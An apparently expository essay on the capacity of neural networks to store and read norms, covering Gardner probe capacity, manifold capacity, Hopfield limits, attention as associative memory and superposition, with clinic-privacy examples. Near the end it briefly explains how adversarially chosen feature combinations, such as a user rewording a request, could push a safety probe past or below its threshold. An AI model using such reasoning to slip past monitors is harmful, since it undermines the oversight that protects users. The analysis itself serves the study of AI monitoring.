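So far, half of the situations have been labelled "yes". Hazards are much rarer in ordinary traffic, which raises the capacity. Chung (2017) notes in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* that in Gardner's theory the capacity grows without limit as the share of positive labels goes to zero.

Clark and Sompolinsky's budget explains the growth and can be used to calculate it. The flagged situations must now read above a threshold and the others below it, and the best threshold minimizes the mean squared shortfall. If 1% of situations are flagged, this threshold is about 1.7. About 96% of the harmless situations fall below it by chance and use none of the budget.

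| Share flagged | Situations per dimension | Situations in the example model | Flagged among them | Information per weight (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 16,000 | 1,600 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 19 | 78,600 | 790 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 119 | 487,000 | 490 | 1.4 |

A probe for a hazard that occurs once in a thousand situations can therefore fit almost half a million arbitrary verdicts, but the number of flagged situations among them falls from 4,096 to about 490. A rare label also carries little information, since "harmless" is nearly always the right guess, and the information stored per weight declines. For a hazard made up of unrelated special cases, the fourth column matters most, because it shows that one probe can pick out fewer special cases as the hazard gets rarer.

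A margin costs capacity here too. With 1% flagged, requiring a margin of 1 brings the total down from 78,600 situations to about 26,500.

### From points to clouds

All these figures treat a situation as a single point. In practice, a request for a fraudulent job advert can arrive in English or Malay, politely or rudely, in one line or in ten, and the verdict should be the same each time. The situation then corresponds to a cloud of activations, and a probe succeeds only if the whole cloud lies on the correct side. SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky extended Gardner's theory to this case. Their manifold capacity is the largest number of clouds per dimension for which a typical random labelling still has a working probe. ("Manifold" is their word for a cloud, which they first applied to the activity that an object causes in the brain when it is seen from different angles.)

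A cloud costs capacity through its radius R, measured relative to the distance between its centre and the origin, and through its dimension D, the number of independent directions in which it extends. For ball-shaped clouds with a large D, Chung's thesis gives

capacity = (1 + R²) × α(κ + R√D),

where α is Gardner's formula for points. The term R√D acts as an additional margin. A probe usually picks up a little of each of the D directions, and the cloud's nearest point to the boundary is about R√D closer than its centre. If the centre clears the boundary by that much more, the whole cloud does.

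| Cloud | Clouds per dimension | Clouds in the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Single points | 2 | 8,192 |
| R = 0.1, D = 25 | 0.97 | 3,976 |
| R = 0.1, D = 100 | 0.52 | 2,149 |
| R = 0.2, D = 100 | 0.21 | 853 |
| R = 1, D = 100 | 0.02 | 81 |
| Unlimited size, D = 100 | 0.01 | 41 |

Halving the radius of a small cloud raises capacity as much as dividing its dimension by four. In the last row, the clouds are so large that the probe has to be perpendicular to every direction in which any of them extends. Each cloud then uses up 100 dimensions, and the capacity is 1/D, or 0.01. Paraphrase can therefore reduce capacity far more than a margin of 1 does for points, which lowers it from 2 to 0.52.

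The theory also covers irregular clouds by giving each one an effective radius and an effective dimension. For a small ellipsoid, the square of the extra margin is the sum of its squared radii, so a hundred slight variations in wording can require as much extra margin as 25 variations of twice the size.

Two further results in the thesis matter for values. The first is that a probe can classify many more clouds when they extend in the same directions than when each has its own. Suppose that every situation varies without limit along the same 100 directions, which represent things like language, length and politeness, and that nothing else varies. A probe perpendicular to those directions ignores the variation in every cloud. That leaves 3,996 dimensions and room for 7,992 situations, compared with 41 if each cloud had its own 100 directions. A model that represents politeness the same way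 everywhere therefore has far more room for distinct verdicts than one that represents it differently in each situation.

The second result limits the gain from rare labels. When the clouds are balls with a large radius R, the capacity stays at about one cloud per dimension as long as the flagged share is above 1/R, however high the capacity for single points is. A rare hazard that people can phrase in very many ways may therefore gain little from being rare.

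### Measuring clouds in real models

These formulas assume clouds with random positions, which a trained model doesn't have, so researchers now measure capacity directly. They project P clouds of real activations onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions, until a boundary separates the labelled groups only half the time. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) defines capacity as P divided by the number of dimensions at that point. The projection is needed because a few hundred texts can be separated under any labels in a full layer of several thousand dimensions. The number of random dimensions they need measures how well the model has organised them.

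Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, break this measured capacity down into

capacity = Ψ × (1 + 1/R²) / D,

with an effective radius R, an effective dimension D and a factor Ψ between 0 and 1 that they call utility. The formula seems to recommend compressing each cloud as far as possible, but their results for image classifiers suggest caution. Classifiers whose class clouds had a lower dimension and lower utility did worse when new probes had to sort classes that were absent from training. The team then compared two published versions of each of 20 architectures. Where the older version had the higher dimension and utility, it also did better on new classes, despite its lower accuracy on the original ones. If language models behave in the same way, training that squeezes the listed hazards into tight clouds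 could make unlisted hazards harder to read.

The first measurements in language models concerned words and grammar. In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), Mamou, Le and colleagues studied BERT, three models derived from it and OpenAI's original GPT, all of width 768. They built one cloud from 50 occurrences for each of 80 common words, 33 parts of speech and 61 types of meaning, among other categories. By Cover's count, 50 points with no shared structure need 25 dimensions, which implies a floor of 0.04 clouds per dimension. Models with random, untrained weights stayed close to this floor.

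In the trained models, when a word was masked and the model had to predict it from context, the capacity for words, parts of speech and meanings rose from layer to layer, as the clouds became smaller, lower in dimension and less correlated with each other. When the word was visible, its cloud was most separable at the start and became less so as the model mixed in context. So even at a fixed width, a category's capacity depends on the layer and on whether the word is masked.

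Capacity also depends on the task in the prompt. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) used sentences that each had a sentiment, a topic and an intent, with five categories of each kind and 100 test sentences per category. They asked the model to classify one of the three and measured the capacity for all three at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Worked examples of the requested task raised the capacity for its categories. In the later layers, adding more examples lowered the capacity for the other two kinds. By analogy, a model sorting messages by topic might keep harmful intent less separable than one judging intent, but the study tested ordinary text categories, not hazards.

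The same experiments show that high capacity doesn't guarantee a correct answer. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy on sentiment ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on which examples the researchers chose. The capacity in the final layer hardly changed, and even in the worst runs it was well above its level with a plain instruction. The sentiments remained separable, but the model's output step often failed to use the separation.

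### Rise and fall during reasoning

The most detailed results come from tracking capacity while a model reasons step by step. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) gave Mistral's Ministral 3 8B Reasoning model 256 nested logical expressions. Each had 31 steps, such as "True and False", whose results fed into later steps. The model answered 99.2% of the expressions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 59% when it had to answer immediately.

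At fixed points in the written reasoning, the researchers sorted the 256 activations into two clouds, by whether a given step came out true or false, and measured the capacity for them. The capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote that step's result, then fell almost to the level of random labels. It rose again, but less, when the result was needed for a later step. Trained probes could still read the result with over 90% accuracy during the next two steps, when the capacity had already collapsed. The activations therefore still contained the result, although it was no longer the main difference between them.

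A second task is closer to the way norms work. The model read a paragraph about an applicant and compared age, income, credit score and savings with set limits. It then combined the four verdicts using "and" and "or" rules to decide whether the applicant was eligible. The capacity for each criterion rose and fell in the same way, and for the earlier criteria it rose again when the model combined the verdicts. This rise also occurred when the prompt barred the model from writing out the earlier verdicts at the combining step, so the model wasn't just preparing to repeat a word. Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b, showed the same pattern on the logic task, and Qwen2.5-7B showed it on a looser version of the eligibility task.

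Chun and colleagues conclude that the model makes a concept separable only while it is using it, which frees room in the activation vector for the next step. They point out that the activations varied in only about ten dimensions throughout. The rise and fall in separability is well supported by results from several models and two tasks, but the explanation is less certain. All 256 texts followed one template, so their activations had few ways to differ. A handful of true-or-false results in a layer thousands of dimensions wide is also far below the Gardner limit, so a shortage of linear separability can't be the reason the model stops keeping them separable.

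Timing matters when checking whether a model separates two values. A measurement taken a few words after the model has weighed a patient's privacy might show almost no capacity for that concept, even though the model separated it clearly when it made the decision. Chun and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models on problems with a fixed structure, and they leave open whether wider models, or models reasoning freely, behave the same way.

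## How many norms can be stored as memories (the Hopfield limit)

A probe returns one verdict for a fully described situation. Recall is harder, because part of a norm has to bring back the rest. For example, "a daughter asks for her mother's test results" should bring back the setting (a clinic), the condition (the mother hasn't agreed) and the verdict (refuse). *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network that recalls this way. Its example is a bibliographic reference that the network should complete from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)". A network of this kind with width d holds about 0.138d unrelated memories if recall can get a few entries wrong, and fewer if it can't. Later designs hold far more, and one of them uses the same formula as the attention step in a language model.

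### Storing and recalling a pattern

The network has d units, each with the value +1 or −1. (Hopfield used 0 and 1. Switching to ±1 doubles the number of memories at the same accuracy.) To store a norm, somebody first codes it as a pattern of d such values, some for the situation and some for the verdict. Call the patterns ξ¹, ξ² and so on up to P. The Hebb rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, then sets the weight between units i and j:

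wᵢⱼ = (1/d) Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ, summed over all P memories, with wᵢᵢ = 0.

The weight between two units is positive if they have the same value in most memories and negative if they usually differ. Recall starts from an incomplete or faulty pattern s. The units update one at a time, in random order. Each unit adds up its input hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ sⱼ and takes the sign of the result as its new value. Recall ends when the units stop changing.

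It always does end, because the quantity

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

which physicists call the energy, never rises. When unit i changes, E changes by −hᵢ times the change in sᵢ, and the unit only ever moves towards the sign of hᵢ. The network therefore slides downhill into a valley, a state that no single change can improve. Storage works if the memories lie at the bottoms of valleys.

Suppose a network of eight units stores memory A, (+, +, +, +, −, −, −, −), and memory B, (+, +, −, −, +, +, −, −). The Hebb rule gives unit 1 a weight of 0.25 to unit 2, −0.25 to units 7 and 8, and zero to the others. If the network starts from A with unit 1 wrong, that unit's input is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, so it switches to +1. This restores A and lowers the energy from −1.5 to −3.

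The input can also be written in terms of whole memories. Apart from a small correction for the missing self-connections, it is

h = m₁ξ¹ + m₂ξ² + … + m_P ξᴾ,

where each m is the overlap between a memory and the current state: the share of entries that agree minus the share that differ. The network adds up all its memories, each weighted by its resemblance to the current state. Most of the improvements below amount to a better choice of these weights.

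### Interference between memories

*Storage Capacity in Associative Networks for (Near) Perfect Recall* (Kleinfeld, 2005) starts the capacity calculation by placing the network exactly in one of its memories and checking whether it stays there. That memory contributes 1 to each unit's input, in the correct direction. The other memories contribute interference, which is the sum of roughly P × d random terms of +1 or −1, divided by d. The interference has mean zero and variance P/d, which is the load α. A unit flips if the interference exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, so the chance of a flip is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1/√α.

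Flips then cause more flips. Each wrong entry reduces the overlap with the correct memory and tends to raise the overlaps with others. Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, gives an estimate of the lowest energy among states in which a fraction δ of the entries is wrong. Up to a constant factor and offset, it is

−(1 − 2δ)² − (√α + √(2/π) e^(−ν²/2))²,

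where ν is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. The first term rises as the state moves away from the memory. The second falls, because the flipped entries fit the other memories better. At a low load the sum has a valley close to δ = 0, and at a load of about 0.138 that valley disappears. Just before it does, its lowest point is at δ = 1.6%.

| Memories in the example model | Load α | Wrong entries at the first check | Wrong entries after settling |
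|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 0.03 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 246 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 410 | 0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| 565 | 0.138 | 15 | 67 |
| 820 | 0.20 | 52 | memory lost |

With a width of 4,096, the limit is about 565 memories, each with about 67 wrong entries. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky derived the limit in 1985 with the non-rigorous replica method. According to Stojnic, their value was 0.1379 memories per neuron, and later refinements raised it only to 0.1382. The best rigorous result he cites is a lower bound of 0.113, or 463 memories at this width.

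If every entry has to be right, the limit grows more slowly than d. The chance that one entry flips is roughly e^(−d/2P). A memory has d entries, so it probably survives intact if d × e^(−d/2P) is below 1, which means P < d/(2 ln d). For all P memories to survive, P × d × e^(−d/2P) must be below 1, which halves the limit to d/(4 ln d). Robert McEliece and colleagues proved both results in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987). For d = 4,096, the limits are 246 and 123 memories. These figures are slightly low because the formulas omit a factor that still matters at this width. With 246 memories, only about one in eleven has a wrong entry. Komlos and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, proved that below d/(4 ln d) the network also corrects a faulty cue, even if a fixed share of its entries is wrong and an adversary chose which ones.

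Such a network could store Claude's merged list of 339 values with about one wrong entry per value, if the patterns were unrelated. The full list of 3,307 would be almost six times the limit.

### Past the limit

Hopfield simulated a network with 100 units. With 5 memories, recall was nearly always exact. With 15, about half of the memories led to a stable state with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to a quite different state. With 500, none of the stored memories were stable.

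Overload therefore damages old memories as well as new ones. If a company overloaded a Hopfield network by adding an 800th rule, it would lose the first 799 as well as the new one. Hopfield's remedy was to cap the weights, for example at ±3 before scaling, and ignore any further increase. The network then keeps recent memories and gradually loses old ones, which is little improvement if the oldest rules are the important ones.

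Even when Hopfield severely overloaded a network of 100 units with 500 memories, he could usually tell a stored pattern from a new one, because more units changed at the start when the pattern was new. A network this overloaded could no longer complete a norm, but an observer could usually tell whether it had stored that norm.

### False memories

The energy also has valleys that match no stored memory. When Hopfield started a network of 30 units and 5 memories from random states, about 85% of the runs ended in a stored memory or its mirror image, and 5% ended very close to one. The remaining 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning".

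Some false memories are blends of real ones, such as a pattern that gives each unit the value shared by at least two of three unrelated memories. This blend agrees with each memory on 75% of entries, so each overlap is 0.5. The input to a unit then has magnitude 1.5 where all three memories agree and 0.5 where only two do. In both cases it matches the unit's current sign, so the blend is stable. Its valley is shallower than a real memory's (−0.375d compared with −0.5d), and its weakest units receive half the usual input, so interference destroys it at a lower load.

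Two similar memories can blend in this way, but two unrelated ones don't, because nothing determines the entries on which they differ. Hopfield stored seven random memories in 100 units and added an eighth that differed from one of them in 30, 20 or 10 entries. With 30 differing entries, both memories were usually stable. With 20, they were usually distinct but displaced, and with 10 they often fused into one.

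A clinic's assistant might store two norms, "do not give a patient's results to a relative" and "give them to a relative who is the patient's legal guardian". If their patterns differ in 5% of the 4,096 entries, including those that encode the verdict, their overlap is 0.9. When the network's state matches the first norm, that norm contributes 1 to the signal at each of the 205 entries where the patterns differ, and the second contributes 0.9 in the opposite direction. This leaves a signal of only 0.1 to counter interference from the other stored patterns.

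In general, the signal on the distinguishing entries is 2f, where f is the fraction of entries that differ. The table shows how many unrelated memories it takes to make a distinguishing entry as likely to flip at the first check as an ordinary entry is at the 0.138d limit.

| Entries that differ | Signal | Other memories the pair tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated) | 1 | 565 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 141 |
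| 10% | 0.2 | 23 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 6 |

With 100 other norms in the network, about a quarter of the 205 entries would flip at the first check. The state then moves towards the midpoint between the two norms, where their contributions cancel. The resulting norm is still about relatives and test results, but its verdict depends on interference from rules about cafés and blenders.

### A component that all memories share

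The 0.138d limit assumes that memories are unrelated, but the norms for one clinic would have much in common. If each memory agrees with a common template on 60% of entries instead of 50%, its overlap with the template is a = 0.2, and any two memories have an average overlap of a², or 0.04. When the network recalls one memory, each of the others therefore adds a little of itself to the input, and these additions no longer cancel. P memories push every unit towards the template with a strength of about P × a³.

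An entry where a norm departs from the template has a signal of 1 to resist this push, so it flips once P exceeds 1/a³. This limit is 125 memories for a = 0.2, 37 if the memories agree with the template on 65% of entries, and 8 if they agree on 75%. It doesn't depend on the network's width, because a wider network reduces random interference but not a push that all the memories exert in the same direction. Above the limit, the network recalls the template whatever the cue.

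Stojnic studies networks that store several noisy copies of each "archetype" but never the archetype itself. In simulations with 1,000 units and 2,000 copies in all, he started the network near an archetype and checked whether it settled there. When the copies are almost perfect, his theory requires about 14.5 per archetype, so 2,000 copies are enough for about 138 archetypes, the usual Hopfield limit for 1,000 units. Noisier copies raise the number needed per archetype. Merging copies this way would be useful if they were differently worded statements of one norm, because the network would extract the norm behind them. If they were a norm and its exceptions, the network would lose the exceptions.

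### Repairs to the Hebb rule

One can subtract the shared part before storing anything, so that the Hebb rule uses ξᵢ − a in place of ξᵢ, where a is the average value of an entry. The overlaps between different memories then average to zero, and the push towards the template disappears. The units also need a shifted threshold, since rare and common values no longer get equal support. With both changes, the first-check error rate is the same as for unrelated memories. But the subtraction only removes what all the memories share, so it does little for the two norms about relatives, which have far more in common with each other than with the rest.

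Sparse patterns reduce the overlaps themselves. The units take the values 0 and 1, and only a few are 1 in any memory. *On the capacity of a new model of associative memory* (2014) cites a non-rigorous result by Shun-ichi Amari that a network can store on the order of (d/ln d)² patterns if each has about ln d active units. For the example model, with 4,096 units, that means about 8 active units per pattern and a capacity of around 240,000 times an unspecified constant. Two such patterns share 0.016 active units on average. Each sparse pattern carries only about 81 bits, however, compared with 4,096 for an ordinary pattern. According to *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a network has to change both its storage rule and its recall procedure to benefit from sparsity.

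The pseudo-inverse rule, which the same review describes, removes all interference between stored memories by correcting each memory's weight for its overlaps with the others. The two clinic norms have an overlap of 0.9, so the first norm's weight becomes 5.26m₁ − 4.74m₂ instead of m₁. This equals 1 when the network is in the first norm and 0 when it is in the second. The cat probe corrected for overlapping features in the same way, and in both cases the large coefficients magnify noise. The rule works for up to d independent patterns, but close to that number almost every state is stable, and the network no longer corrects errors. The rule also needs all the overlaps at once, whereas the Hebb rule can add one memory at a time.

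The storage limit with the best possible weights follows from the previous section. *Neural networks* (2023) explains that each unit's incoming weights form a probe that must predict the unit's value from the other units, so the limit for unrelated memories is Gardner's 2d, or 8,192. The Hebb rule reaches 7% of that limit.

### Sharper energies

All these networks use weights between pairs of units. In 2016, Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield proposed the dense associative memory, a network with a different energy. In the ordinary network, the energy is (up to constants) minus the sum of the squared overlaps, m². Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power n, so each memory contributes to the input in proportion to mⁿ⁻¹ instead of m.

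A higher power suppresses interference because unrelated memories have small overlaps, typically 1/√d, or 0.016 in the example model. With n = 3, the overlap is squared, so such a memory has a weight of about 1/d, or 0.00024, while the correct memory keeps a weight of 1. The variance of the interference falls from P/d at n = 2 to 3P/d² at n = 3. For a general power it is P × (1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3))/dⁿ⁻¹, so capacity grows as dⁿ⁻¹, or as dⁿ⁻¹/ln d if recall must be free of errors.

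| Power n | Weight of each memory | Memories in the example model (a given one probably exact) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | m | 246 |
| 3 | m² | 336,000 |
| 4 | m³ | 275 million |

The extra memories need extra storage. With n = 3, the network has a weight for every triple of units, about 11 billion, compared with 8.4 million for pairs. It stores 0.12 bits per weight in both cases, and slightly less with n = 4. The network can instead keep the patterns in a list and compute the overlaps directly, but then the list takes up the space. With a higher power, the limit is therefore the size of the storage rather than the width of the network.

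An exponential function goes further than any power. Lucibello and Mézard, in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, analyse a version by Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues, in which the units can take any value. Its energy is

E(x) = −(1/λ) ln Σ e^(λ x·ξ) + ½‖x‖²,

where the sum runs over all memories and λ sets the sharpness. Take λ = 1, memories whose entries are independent normal variables with variance 1, and a state x equal to one of them. The correct memory then adds about e^d to the sum. Each of the others adds e^(d/2) on average, so the correct one dominates as long as there are fewer than e^(d/2) memories. Lucibello and Mézard show that this is the exact threshold for recalling a typical memory, and that a larger λ doesn't raise it. For d = 4,096, it is a number with 890 digits. They also show that the network can recall every one of its memories if there are fewer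 than about 2^(d/4), which is 2¹⁰²⁴.

No computer could hold such a list, and Lucibello and Mézard note that evaluating the energy takes an exponential number of operations. For lists of realistic length, the high capacity lets the network retrieve a memory from a poor cue. If it held 260,000 random memories, as many as there are distinct rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101, a cue with a cosine similarity of about 0.08 to the right memory would be enough to retrieve it.

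### The link to attention

One step downhill in this energy replaces the state x with

a₁ξ¹ + a₂ξ² + … + a_P ξᴾ, where each a is e^(λ x·ξ) divided by the sum of all such terms.

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, does the same calculation in its attention step. It computes a query vector for the current token and compares it with the key vector of every token it can attend to. The exponential function turns these comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The two formulas are identical if the memories serve as both keys and values and x is the query. In practice, a transformer normally has different keys and values, and it takes one step per layer instead of repeating the step until the state settles.

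Transformers also divide the comparisons by the square root of the width, which reduces the sharpness. Lucibello and Mézard find that the capacity for random memories then falls from e^(d/2) to about e^√d. An attention head in Llama-3.1-8B works with 128 dimensions, so its capacity would be about e^√128, or 82,000 memories. This estimate is rough, because training can lengthen the keys and queries, which would restore the sharpness.

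The memories in an attention step are the tokens of the current text, so this capacity applies to norms written in the prompt, such as an operator's list of rules. It suggests that a head can pick out the relevant passage of a long policy if the passages have sufficiently different keys. Lucibello and Mézard, citing Ramsauer and colleagues, report that when retrieval fails in a continuous network of this type, the weights on the memories become nearly equal and the output approaches the average of all the memories. Norms learned in training but absent from the prompt have to come from the model's weights.

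### Norms in the weights of a trained model

The 0.138d limit doesn't apply to those weights. Training adjusts them over many steps to reduce errors, whereas the Hebb rule adds up the patterns. The weights also aren't symmetric, so there is no energy function that must decrease as the model runs, and each layer processes its input once instead of updating it repeatedly until it stops changing.

A closer counterpart is a single weight matrix that turns one vector into another. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which trained transformer layers behaved like stores of such vector pairs. The simplest model stores p pairs, each made up of a random key vector e and a random target vector u. Here the key stands for a situation and the target for its verdict. A d × d matrix W multiplies the key, and each target's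 score is its dot product with the result. Recall succeeds if, for every key, the correct target scores higher than the other p − 1.

The interference has the same origin as in a Hopfield network. If correct scores are around 1, the score of a wrong target varies around zero with a variance of p/d². The highest of p such scores is about √(2 ln p) standard deviations above zero. It stays below 1 as long as

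p ln p / d² < ½.

Barnfield and colleagues proved that, when d is large, this is the exact threshold below which some matrix recalls all the pairs and above which none does. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied a variant in which each key has its own set of competing targets. They derived the same value for it with Gardner's method and then proved it. The quantity p ln p / d² serves as the load. For d = 4,096, the threshold is about 628,000 pairs.

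| Matrix with d = 4,096 | p ln p / d² | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb rule | 0.125 | 174,000 |
| Best matrix of rank 1,024 | 0.31 | 400,000 |
| Best matrix of rank 2,048 | 0.46 | 580,000 |
| Best matrix of any rank | 0.5 | 628,000 |

A matrix of rank 1,024 passes everything through 1,024 intermediate dimensions and has half as many adjustable numbers as a full matrix, yet it stores almost two thirds as many pairs. Giorlandino and colleagues proved that this many pairs fit, but their proof that no more can fit covers only their variant. The 260,000 rules of thumb would produce a load of 0.19, which is too high for the Hebb rule but well below the limit of the best matrix.

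The Hebb rule does worse because its correct scores vary as much as the wrong ones, so a few keys fail by chance long before the typical key does. Giorlandino and colleagues found that near the limit, trained matrices and the best matrix in theory instead raise each correct score just above the highest wrong score expected. A matrix close to capacity therefore recalls every verdict with hardly any margin, and a small disturbance could replace a verdict with one from another situation.

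At realistic widths the threshold is probably higher than 628,000, because it approaches the formula very slowly as width grows. In both teams' simulations, matrices stored more pairs than the formula allows. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the condition is closer to d² = p(2 ln p − 3 ln ln p), which gives around 860,000 pairs for the example model if the remaining terms are small. Their proof also shows how far the example model is from the large-width limit. The proof uses a block of coordinates to repair the failures of the Hebb rule, and treats that block as a small share of the width. The share shrinks so slowly that for 628,000 pairs the block would take up 72% of the width.

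An intermediate layer may not need to rank the right verdict first, because later layers can narrow the choice. Barnfield and colleagues calculate the capacity when the correct target only has to score above the average of the top 1% of its competitors. The logarithm then drops out of the capacity formula, and the matrix can hold 0.123d² pairs, or 2.07 million, with a vanishing share of failures. However, the shortlist for each situation would contain about 20,000 verdicts.

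All these figures assume that every situation has its own verdict, such as "decline, and point her to the patient portal". If the only verdicts are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the choice depends only on the difference between their two scores, which a single probe with 4,096 weights can compute. For arbitrary verdicts, Gardner's limit of 8,192 norms then applies, however large the matrix is. A matrix can store 628,000 norms only because it stores which of 628,000 responses belongs to each, about 19 bits per norm.

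The vectors in a trained model aren't random either. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that if the vectors are normally distributed but spread further in some directions than in others, the threshold stays the same, because the matrix can undo the stretching. The Hebb rule doesn't correct for the stretching. The theorem also doesn't cover norms that come in close pairs. If the keys for "a relative asks" and "a relative who is the legal guardian asks" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the matrix has to turn a difference less than half as long as either key into two opposite verdicts.

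## How many concepts fit in one activation vector

A norm stored in a model's weights can only affect an answer if the features it depends on are readable in the activation vector at that moment. The number of dimensions needed depends on the number of features m, the number active at once k, and how reliable the readings have to be. With a million features and 50 active, probes with well-chosen thresholds need about 3,200 dimensions to work on typical inputs, so the example model's 4,096 are enough. Guaranteeing correct readings for every possible combination of 50 features takes far more than 3,200.

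### Interference between random directions

Nobody knows how a trained model arranges a million directions, so theorists usually start with random directions. If each entry of a representation vector is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a coin toss, every vector has length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d. It has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, in the example model.

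Suppose each feature's own vector serves as its probe. Each of the k active features adds a random overlap to the readings of the other probes, and the variances of these overlaps add up to k/d. The interference is therefore typically √(k/d), or 0.11 in the example model. A probe's reading is about 1 ± 0.11 when its feature is present and about 0 ± 0.11 when it is absent. The interference grows only with the square root of k because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

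The total number of features doesn't appear in this formula, but it matters for the rare large overlaps. Garg and colleagues use the fact that two random vectors overlap by more than μ with a probability of at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). A set of m vectors has about m²/2 pairs, so all overlaps probably stay below μ if m is less than about e^(dμ²/4). With 4,096 dimensions, this allows 28,000 directions at μ = 0.1 and 10 billion at μ = 0.15. A million random directions fit with a largest overlap of about 0.12, more than seven times the typical overlap. Such results are associated with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem on compressing points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them.

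A cleverer arrangement can avoid the largest overlaps but can hardly reduce the average. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a bound that holds for any directions and any linear probes, provided each probe reads 1 on its own feature. The squared interference between two features, averaged over all pairs, is at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

The square root of this is 0.0156 for the example model, almost the same as for random directions. In their measurements, random directions came within 0.05% of the bound. All 40 matrices they examined from released models and sparse autoencoders exceeded it, by 0.6% to 20%. When they trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised copy of a model, the excess was at most 0.65%, so most of the excess comes from what the model has learned. Random directions therefore slightly underestimate the interference between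 trained ones. An excess of 20% raises the interference as much as 20% more active features would.

### Reading typical inputs

Suppose the active features are selected at random and every probe has a threshold of 0.5. In the example model, a false alarm then requires interference of 4.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. A single probe for employment scams would give a false alarm in one activation vector out of 330,000, but a million probes would together give about three per vector, alongside the 50 correct detections.

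To get all the readings right, the layer has to be wider. The probability of a false alarm is at most e^(−d/8k), so the expected number among m probes falls below one when

d > 8k ln m.

This is 5,530 dimensions for the example model. The calculation is the same as for exact recall in a Hopfield network, with active features in place of stored memories.

A threshold of 0.5 is wasteful, because almost a million absent features can cause a false alarm while only 50 present ones can be missed. Raising the threshold to θ makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. Avoiding false alarms requires dθ²/2k > ln m, and avoiding misses requires d(1 − θ)²/2k > ln k. The best threshold balances the two, which gives

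d > 2k(√(ln m) + √(ln k))².

The example model then needs 3,240 dimensions, with a threshold of 0.65. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both widths are sharp limits for random directions. As k and m/k grow, the chance that all m readings are correct tends to 1 above the limit and to 0 below it. If ln k is negligible next to ln m, the second formula simplifies to 2k ln m. In the example model, ln k is 3.9 and ln m is 13.8, so ln k is too large to ignore, and the simplified formula gives 1,380 dimensions, less than half the required width.

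At realistic sizes the change is more gradual. With exactly 3,240 dimensions, about one activation vector in six would still contain an error. With 4,096 dimensions and a threshold of 0.62, one in 44 would. The example model is therefore wide enough if its thresholds are well chosen, but too narrow if they are all at 0.5.

The m in these formulas is the number of probes that must all be right at once. An operator who only needs correct readings for Claude's 3,307 values can set m to 3,307 instead of a million, which lowers the requirement at a threshold of 0.5 from 5,530 dimensions to about 3,200. However, k must still count every active feature, because each one interferes with the value probes.

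### Searching for the active features

Probes treat interference as noise, although it comes from other features whose directions are fixed. A decoder given all the directions can search for a small set of features that adds up to the activation. This is a problem in compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. Its standard method, basis pursuit, finds the feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduce the activation exactly.

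Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved in 2006 that basis pursuit recovers every combination of k features exactly if the width is some constant times k ln(m/k) and the directions are suitable, as random directions usually are. For typical inputs whose features have positive strengths, Li and colleagues cite a constant of about 2, which gives 990 dimensions for the example model.

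Basis pursuit can work with so little width because identifying 50 features out of a million takes only 782 bits. But it has to solve an optimisation problem for each activation vector, whereas a network layer only computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function. According to Shi and colleagues, the encoder of the usual sparse autoencoder is also a linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity, and it doesn't search for a sparse solution. Basis pursuit is also exact only when the activation is free of noise, and it needs the complete list of directions, which researchers don't have for any language model.

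### Reading every combination

Treating the features as a random selection doesn't work when somebody chooses them on purpose. In the example model with random directions, the 50 features that overlap most with the scam probe would push its reading to 3.2 without any scam in the text, and eight of them are enough to push it past 0.5. Eight features with strongly negative overlaps could hide a real scam. A user who rewrites a request until a monitor stops flagging it is searching for a combination like this, although it may be impossible to write a text with exactly those features.

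Garg and colleagues ask how wide the layer must be for every reading to be within ε of the truth, whichever k features are active. They prove that a width of order k² ln m is enough. Their proof takes random directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k and uses each vector as its own probe. Even if all k overlaps have the same sign, they add up to less than ε. Putting μ = ε/k into the earlier formula for random directions gives

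d = 4k² ln m / ε².

For the example model and an error of 0.5, this is about 550,000 dimensions, 135 times its actual width.

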